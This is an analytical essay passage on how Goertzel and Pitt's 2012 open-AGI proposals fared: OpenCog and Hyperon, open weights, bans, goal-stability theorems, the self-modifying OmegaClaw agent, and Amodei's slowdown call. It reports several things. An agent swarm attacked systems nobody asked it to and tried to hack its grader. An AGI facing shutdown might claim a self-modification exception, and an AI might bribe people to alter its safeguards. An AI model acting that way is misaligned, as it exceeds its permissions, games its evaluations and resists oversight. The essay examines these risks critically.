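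Developers abandoned some of the parts that mattered to the 2012 paper. Goertzel and Pitt wanted probabilistic logic to extend ethical rules to new cases, and attention networks to keep good early habits in place. The 2024 overview lists the original versions of both as no longer maintained. The notice on the old repository describes OpenPsi, the model of motivation, as a "mashup of two unrelated ideas" that someone still needed to untangle.

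The AtomSpace, OpenCog's knowledge store, did better. Open Hub counted 2,807 commits to it in the year to January 2026, about four times as many as the year before, though only three people made them. Open code had a real benefit here, because it let a few enthusiasts carry on with the old system after Goertzel and others had left it for a new one.

The new system is Hyperon. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) explain that the original OpenCog was hard to use and scale up. Two developers had connected it to Torch, a neural-network library, but OpenCog ran far more slowly than the neural networks, especially on graphics chips. Around 2020, several developers began to consider rebuilding the system almost from scratch.

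Hyperon keeps the AtomSpace and adds a programming language, MeTTa. MeTTa programs are stored in the AtomSpace alongside the knowledge they work on. For example, a developer can store the rule that if something is human, it is mortal. If someone then asks what follows from Socrates being human, the system matches the question to the rule, substitutes "Socrates" for "something", and returns that Socrates is mortal.

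MeTTa stores rules in the same form as facts, so a program can look up its own rules and rewrite them. In the earlier example, developers could read the game character's rule about asking before taking supplies, which should help with oversight. But the character could also change that rule, which makes the paper's questions about stable goals and self-improvement more pressing.

Goertzel knew that creating a new programming language was a risk. He had once decided that AGI researchers should resist the temptation, because so many had realized after 30 years that they had spent most of their careers on programming languages. He thought his team was different because they had already built prototypes and knew what they needed.

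Hyperon's other parts include a distributed AtomSpace for very large knowledge bases, new versions of the logic and attention systems, evolutionary learning, and neural networks that don't learn by the usual method. In spring 2026 Goertzel described the infrastructure as early but scalable, and said his colleagues were still building the full AGI architecture on top of it.

The public code is at a similar stage. Hyperon's developers opened its repository in September 2021. In February 2026 they published version 0.2.10 on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, and it was still the newest version there in October. They describe Hyperon on PyPI as at an "active pre-alpha stage". According to TrueAGI's *Releases*, two developers made all the changes in that version, most of them to documentation. Open Hub's *hyperon-experimental* listed 13 active contributors and about 30,000 lines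 of code in late 2025.

These figures leave out some of the work, including PeTTa, a separate program for running MeTTa. Hammer's *MeTTa language transpiler* announced PeTTa and reported that it ran about 500 times faster on average than an earlier version of Hyperon. That would do much to fix the old speed problem, although running a language quickly is still far from general intelligence.

### Are open weights what the paper meant?

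The most capable AI systems of 2026 came from closed laboratories that train large language models, not from OpenCog or anything like it. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are some months behind.

Goertzel and Pitt wanted outsiders to take part while developers were still designing the system. Open weights don't ensure this, because a company can train a model in private, with secret data and code, and publish only the finished parameters. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, expects an open-source AI to come with its code and information about its training data as well as its parameters. Critics call it "openwashing" when companies describe a mostly closed system as open source.

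The difference weakens the paper's case. Linus's law is about people finding bugs by reading code, and nobody can do that with a model's billions of numbers. Researchers can still run experiments on the model and study its internal workings, which is more than most closed laboratories allow, but only after the developer has made the main decisions. The developer can also keep its next model private, although nobody can take back the copies already in circulation.

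The risk that Goertzel and Pitt conceded applies fully to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall it. Their reassurance about terrorists is also weaker here. It depended on the difficulty of turning public knowledge into a working system, and an open-weight model already works. So open weights keep most of the danger of open development and only some of its benefits. Publishing them may still be right, since it also stops a few companies from controlling all the capable models, which Goertzel and Pitt would have cared about.

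### Had scaling flattened?

In 2026, Goertzel still thought the closed laboratories were on the wrong path. He wrote that the return on training compute had "flattened measurably" over the last two generations of models. By his account, ten times the compute now only about doubled benchmark performance, and the gains were not in the kinds of generalization that AGI researchers care about.

He named no benchmark and gave no earlier figure for comparison, so we can't tell whether the trend was flattening. If ten times the computing power had always doubled performance, the trend would be expensive but steady.

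Results from later in the year make the claim look worse. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from an organization that Goertzel has chaired, collects the evidence on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September. One of the tests, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI in unfamiliar environments without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and how things behave, and plan. This seems close to the kind of generalization Goertzel had in mind.

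Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human baseline. The test's makers warn that even a near-perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI. Astra's other results were uneven, with 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

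Around the same time, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI reported that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that the company had then used Astra to formalize and verify it. Within ten days in November, AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and several other major results, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). People still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies.

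Capability had clearly not flattened. It is harder to say whether the return on computing power alone had, because these results do not separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 partly support Goertzel's complaint that memory was coming from software built around the models and not from the models themselves, since preserving Astra's reasoning between requests made a big difference. But an adapter was enough to close the gap, so the scores are only weak evidence for a new cognitive architecture.

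### The forecast about bans

Goertzel and Pitt predicted that governments would not ban AGI before or after an "AGI Sputnik moment". That moment has probably come, since it requires only that AGI look close. After Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society objected that neither had given a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. For some older proposals, such as Turing's Imitation Game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

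As of late 2026, no major government has banned AGI research, so the forecast has held up, but some of the reasoning behind it has not. Goertzel and Pitt thought a ban would fail because it would be hard to define what was banned. They asked how intelligent a call-center chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before a ban applied to it, and noted that a workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had failed to agree on a test.

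Two later laws show that a government can set a limit on AI without first defining intelligence, though neither bans AGI. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models have extra duties, and the European Commission can require them to restrict or withdraw a model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses a computing threshold, and requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

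Goertzel and Pitt also expected violations of a ban to be hard to detect. That was reasonable when they imagined AGI coming from a project like OpenCog. It is less reasonable now that laboratories are committing around a hundred billion dollars to computing power, because data centers on that scale are difficult to hide. Their point about competition between countries is still strong, and that competition may be the main reason there is no ban.

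Goertzel and Pitt did allow that if progress stalled after the Sputnik moment, countries might have time to negotiate treaties like those on nuclear weapons. By that reasoning, the plateau Goertzel described in 2026 would have been a good opportunity for the ban he had called unrealistic.

### Was it right to start early?

The ninth proposal suited Goertzel and Pitt, who were building an AGI themselves when they advised the world to build AGI soon. They were open about this, and wrote that the argument was "of course" why they were working on OpenCog. Their interest in the conclusion is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong.

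The argument depends on an unproven assumption that people could have built an AGI with the tools of 2012, or soon after, if they had tried harder. OpenCog did not produce one, and the systems that came closest needed enormous computing power. If AGI required that power, more early work could not have produced it sooner or led to the slow, manageable progress that Goertzel and Pitt wanted.

OpenCog's failure to reach AGI does not settle whether Goertzel and Pitt were right about the benefits. Nobody built an AGI on weak hardware, so nobody knows whether one would have improved slowly or turned out Friendlier. The failure also does not show that openness was the problem. OpenCog was short of money, ran slowly and relied heavily on a few programmers, and a closed version could easily have had the same troubles.

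Powerful hardware arrived before a mature theory of AGI ethics, which looks a lot like the situation Goertzel and Pitt hoped to avoid. But the companies that got ahead were not all indifferent to ethics. Anthropic's experiments on ethical training are close to the eighth proposal, because the researchers tested their ideas on working models and changed the training when it failed. They did this inside a closed laboratory and then published the methods, a combination that Goertzel and Pitt had not planned for.

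## How do Goertzel's later views on AI safety relate to the paper?

Goertzel continued to argue about how to make AGI safe while Hyperon replaced OpenCog. Much of what he says now resembles the 2012 paper. He has changed his mind mainly about how to organize the work, and he now expects events to move much faster.

In October 2025 he restated the old position in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares. As in his post on the "Scary Idea", he accepted that AGI might kill everyone but denied that it almost certainly would. He wrote that nothing can guarantee a good outcome, but that people can choose an AGI's architecture, who owns it, and what work it learns from first. He would start it in education, healthcare and science. He calls AGIs our "mind children" and still expects them to develop as part of the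 Global Brain.

The reply also argues that intelligence and compassion tend to go together, since mammals are smarter and more affectionate than reptiles, and humans empathize with a wider range of creatures than most other mammals do. But mammals also raise helpless young, which could explain their affection just as well. Goertzel and Pitt themselves traced much of human empathy to having a body and parents.

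Goertzel also pointed out that training can change how language models behave, which suggests that people can teach values to a machine. That seems right. He offered it as evidence against the orthogonality thesis, but it fits the thesis better, because if developers can make the same model behave well or badly by changing its training, its intelligence doesn't determine its values.

A reader commenting on the post thought Goertzel had overstated the book's claim. Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques, where developers train a neural network without designing its inner workings. Goertzel doubts that such networks alone will lead to AGI, so the claim might not apply to Hyperon, depending on how much the system relies on them.

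### Is a proof possible after all?

In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt thought that a proof of Friendliness would be very useful but that nobody was likely to find one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposed a more modest kind of proof. Researchers would write a mathematical model of how an AI affects the world and a specification of acceptable behaviour, and a verifier would check the AI against both. The guarantee could be a probability, and it would be only as good as the model.

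Goertzel responded in May 2024 with a post titled "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept", a harsher verdict on the idea than the 2012 paper's.

He sounded more open to them in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, who hosts a show about the risk of extinction from AGI. Goertzel said that language models had become good at working with proof-checking software and that his own designs were already in concise formal terms, but that researchers lacked a usable formal model of the human world. He thought trying to build one would be a very interesting research program, though he saw nobody paying for it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* relies on the same kind of model, so the two sides may be closer than his title suggests.

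### From open code to binding rules

The 2012 paper relied on public code to keep a small group from controlling AGI. After watching OpenAI, Goertzel decided that an open project also needs rules its leaders can't undo.

Goertzel founded SingularityNET in 2017 to run AI on a worldwide network of machines with no central owner. In 2024 it merged its cryptocurrency token with those of two other projects, and the resulting ASI Alliance is developing ASI:Chain, a blockchain, which is a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single owner can quietly alter it. Goertzel described the safeguards in a DL News interview, *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*. Time locks would delay changes so that people could object, and token holders would have a say through elections. Developers could also check what a program would do before running it, although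 this would help less with an AGI that later rewrote itself.

The elections use delegated proof of stake, in which token holders choose who runs the network and people with more tokens have more votes. When Goertzel debated Shapira, all the tokens were worth about $541 million, a small sum for a large AI company, so someone rich enough could buy a good deal of influence. Voting by wealth also differs greatly from the paper's sixth proposal, in which people with opposed views talk until they reach a deep consensus.

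Goertzel began setting up OpenBGI in 2026 as a foundation and a separate company. The foundation would hold the open-source code and what he calls "irrevocable governance" of the mission, while the company would sell products. He wants each to have its own money and staff, with agreements that stop the company from pushing the foundation aside once there is an AGI. The plan is a sensible response to what happened at OpenAI, but when he described it to Shapira, he was still trying to work out the agreements.

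Goertzel is chief executive of SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance, and he heads TrueAGI, the OpenCog Foundation and the AGI Society. SingularityNET kept a reserve of tokens from its first sale to pay developers. None of this shows that he would override a vote, and he has written that nobody should trust any one party, including him, with the first AGI. But the argument that power is widely spread relies mostly on his own descriptions of the design.

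Anyone can copy open code and run it on other machines. This protects the public if the wrong people take control of OpenBGI, but it also means that OpenBGI's rules, even if perfect, couldn't restrain a reckless group that leaves.

### Would a kind AGI stay kind?

Shapira pressed Goertzel on the orthogonality thesis by splitting it into three claims: that a superintelligence with terrible values is possible, that a large share of possible superintelligences would have such values, and that people will actually build one. Goertzel thought the first was probably true and was unsure about the second. Only the third mattered to him, which Shapira agreed was fair. So although Goertzel called the thesis "very dishonest and misleading", they disagreed mainly about what people are likely to build.

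In 2012 Goertzel expected a superintelligence built to calculate pi to end up doing something less idiotic. By 2026 he had tried to show mathematically that a nasty AGI would become compassionate as it grew smarter, but he admitted that he hadn't succeeded. This concession is important because if greater intelligence can't be relied on to repair bad values, the builders have to get the values right at the start.

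Shapira said this was the alignment problem and it was hard. Goertzel thought it was no harder than other major engineering projects, given enough money and the right motives. He compared it to raising children and said his three adult children had turned out pretty nice. Shapira replied that it was hard to tell how much of their compassion was built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion was built in, and said an AGI's designers would have to build the equivalent. But parents never have to build that capacity, so their success is weak evidence of how hard it would be to build.

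Goertzel was more confident about what happens afterwards. He said he had a reasonably rigorous argument, based on fixed-point theorems, that a compassionate superintelligence with the right architecture would probably stay compassionate as it modified itself. He didn't name a paper, but his *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) develops arguments of this kind. He describes its mathematics as semi-formal and only sketches the proofs.

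A fixed point is something that a process leaves unchanged. Take a number, halve it and add 1. Starting from 10, this gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, closer and closer to 2, and 2 itself stays at 2. The process works because each step brings any two numbers closer together. In general, if F is one step of the process and *d* measures distance, the condition is

*d*(F(*x*), F(*y*)) ≤ *c* · *d*(*x*, *y*), for some fixed *c* below 1.

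When this holds, the Contraction Mapping Theorem says that there is exactly one fixed point and that repeating the process leads to it.

Goertzel replaces the numbers with probability distributions over possible states of the AGI, including its goals, and replaces F with a period of self-modification. He gives the AGI a "metagoal", a goal about how to manage its other goals. If the metagoal leads the AGI to choose changes that satisfy the condition, at least on average, its goals should stabilize. He also uses Schauder's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point under different conditions but provides no general way to find it. The AGI would have to search for an approximate fixed point by predicting the effects of possible changes, which takes more computing power and a good understanding of itself.

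The theorems address whether an AGI's goals settle, not which goals it settles on. In the example, every starting number leads to 2. If an AGI's whole range of possible goals behaved that way, a kind AGI and a cruel one would end up with the same goals, and a good upbringing would make no difference. Goertzel therefore needs the condition to hold in a limited region around compassionate goals. He told Shapira that people should start an AGI well inside such a region, but the theorems don't show that one exists or how large it is.

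Shapira agreed that a superintelligence's goals would eventually become stable, but worried that an early version might settle on something horrible for people. This worry is probably also the strongest reply from MIRI's side, because a system that protects its goals will also protect any mistakes in them. Yudkowsky and Soares think training is likely to produce drives that nobody chose, and stability would make those permanent. In 2012, Muehlhauser said that AIs would tend to keep their goals and Goertzel doubted it, but Goertzel is now counting on something similar.

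He also admitted that his mathematical argument doesn't cover systems barely at human level. A superintelligence might simulate the consequences of a change before making it, but a weaker AGI couldn't model itself or the world well enough to do this. Goertzel fears this stage most, because he expects people to fight for control of AGIs that are still weak enough to control.

*Metagoals* also departs from parts of the 2012 advice. Goertzel now rejects guardrails, unchangeable parts and AIs that guard one another as solutions for AGI at human level or beyond. An AGI might bribe or persuade someone to alter the unchangeable part, and guards are useful only if they have good motives. Proposal 7 depended on AGIs correcting one another, though it too assumed that they would have similar ethics.

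Goertzel has also loosened proposal 3, which called for a stable hierarchy of goals. He now allows an AGI's top goals to change gradually. In one version, an AGI could modify itself more adventurously if it couldn't survive or grow within these limits. That exception looks dangerous, since an AGI facing shutdown might decide that it applied.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

Goertzel's team has a small working example of self-modification, called OmegaClaw. Goertzel recalls in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* (2026) that it began when he challenged the researcher Patrick Hammer to make a nicer version of OpenClaw in MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language. OpenClaw is an agent that runs a language model in a loop, so that it can keep choosing and taking actions. According to the developer guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, OmegaClaw's control loop is about 200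 lines long, and users can inspect and change all of it. OmegaClaw also has a symbolic memory of what it did and why.

OmegaClaw can rewrite its own code during a conversation if a user suggests a change to improve its memory or reasoning. Goertzel told Shapira that it sometimes misunderstands what people want and does the wrong thing. Occasionally, its changes stop it from working. At first it changed the running program directly, but the developers altered it to try changes on a copy of itself.

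This supports the paper's advice to learn from early systems. The agent failed in a way that hurt nobody, and the developers found a sensible fix. But the fix differs from the safeguard in proposal 4, which was for an AGI to consult people before changing itself. Running a copy will reveal a change that breaks the agent, but not necessarily one that leaves it working well with worse goals, unless somebody designs a test for that.

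The order of development also matters, because Proposal 4 depended on the AGI having a strong wish to consult others, and OmegaClaw was rewriting itself before it had a sophisticated goal system of any kind. Goertzel planned to add one, with compassion among its top goals, by the end of summer 2026. He considered the current agent too weak to be dangerous by itself, and he kept it connected to the internet because he found it much less interesting when isolated. Keeping it connected for that reason may be fine for OmegaClaw, but it would be a bad habit to carry over to an AGI.

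Later that summer, Goertzel's *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* described a more careful plan for a group of OmegaClaw agents. Their self-improvement would be "incremental, instrumented, and guided and governed", and would begin with measuring how they performed on a set of tests. This plan is much closer to proposal 4. But Goertzel's caution was partly practical, because adjusting dozens of AI components at once makes it too hard to find a combination that works. If better tools solved that problem, developers would need another reason to go slowly.

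### How slow is slow enough?

Goertzel told Shapira that he expected human-level AGI around 2029, perhaps a couple of years earlier or later. He thought it would become far more capable within six to 12 months after that. The AGI might become 10 or 100 times more efficient by rewriting its own software, and better chips could bring a similar gain over the following year or two.

That is slower than the hard takeoff of days or minutes discussed in the 2012 paper, but it leaves little time for people to stay closely involved. Goertzel said he expected months rather than a week only because the AGI might be cautious about altering itself, as a person would be about operating on their own brain. So the slow early phase in proposal 4 would depend largely on the AGI's own caution, and he acknowledged that a race between American and Chinese AGIs could remove that caution.

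Decentralization might not help much at that speed either. Shapira couldn't see how a balance would emerge if many groups had superhuman AI. Goertzel expected superintelligences to form a "mindplex", something between a society and a single mind, because cooperating solves more problems than fighting. But the mindplex would come after the dangerous period. During that period, he said, the realistic choice was between many groups with AGIs and a few powerful leaders with one each. He may be right to prefer many groups, but he and Pitt had already conceded in 2012 that a community of AGIs couldn't stop a member that suddenly advanced far beyond the others.

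Earlier in the debate, Shapira had asked Goertzel to imagine a dial that could make everyone's next AI breakthroughs arrive in half the time. Goertzel first said he would want a better dial, because so much depends on who builds AGI and how. Then he said he would speed things up, since his own team would get there first anyway. Speeding everyone up equally wouldn't change which team got there first, but it would halve the time available for working out AGI ethics, which under proposal 8 should keep pace with the software.

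Proposal 9's argument for haste no longer helps Goertzel, because it depended on computers being weak. His other reason for haste is that war and engineered weapons could destroy humanity without AGI. But he said he had no rational way to estimate either danger, and when Shapira asked for his probability of doom, he joked that it was pi percent. Goertzel and Pitt also declined to put a number on the odds in the 2012 paper. Without such estimates, it is hard to argue that hurrying is the safer choice.

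### The call to pace the frontier

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to advance drastically faster that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The swarm did little damage, but Amodei feared that one with similar motives and greater abilities could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

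Amodei proposed slowing AI development without halting training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators working inside the companies would confirm that they had. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators whether or not other companies did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He thought researchers now had plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

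This is very close to the paper's fourth and eighth proposals, which were to keep early self-improvement slow and to allow time to learn from each generation of AI.

In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) agreed that companies were not being careful enough and that the risks were real. But he thought that sincere worry had become mixed with self-interest and elitism. He explained this partly by arguing that evolution left people torn between helping themselves and helping their group, and that they tell themselves flattering stories about how well they balance the two.

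The suspicion is reasonable. Under Amodei's plan, leading companies would help set limits on AI progress, and he said they could keep their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown. Smaller developers have good reason to ask who would write the limits. But the plan could serve Amodei's interests and still be right, and Goertzel's account of human motives doesn't show that an extra year of safety research would be wasted.

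In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026), Goertzel argued that the problem is how to design the whole system rather than a choice between fast and slow, and he considers his own decentralized framework the best available bet. But even a good design takes time to test, as his own experience with OmegaClaw illustrates. He also wrote in his reply to Amodei that everyone is prone to self-deception and that grandiosity had got the better of him more than once. This candid admission is a reason to be wary of his answer about the dial, which relied on his belief that he would win the race.
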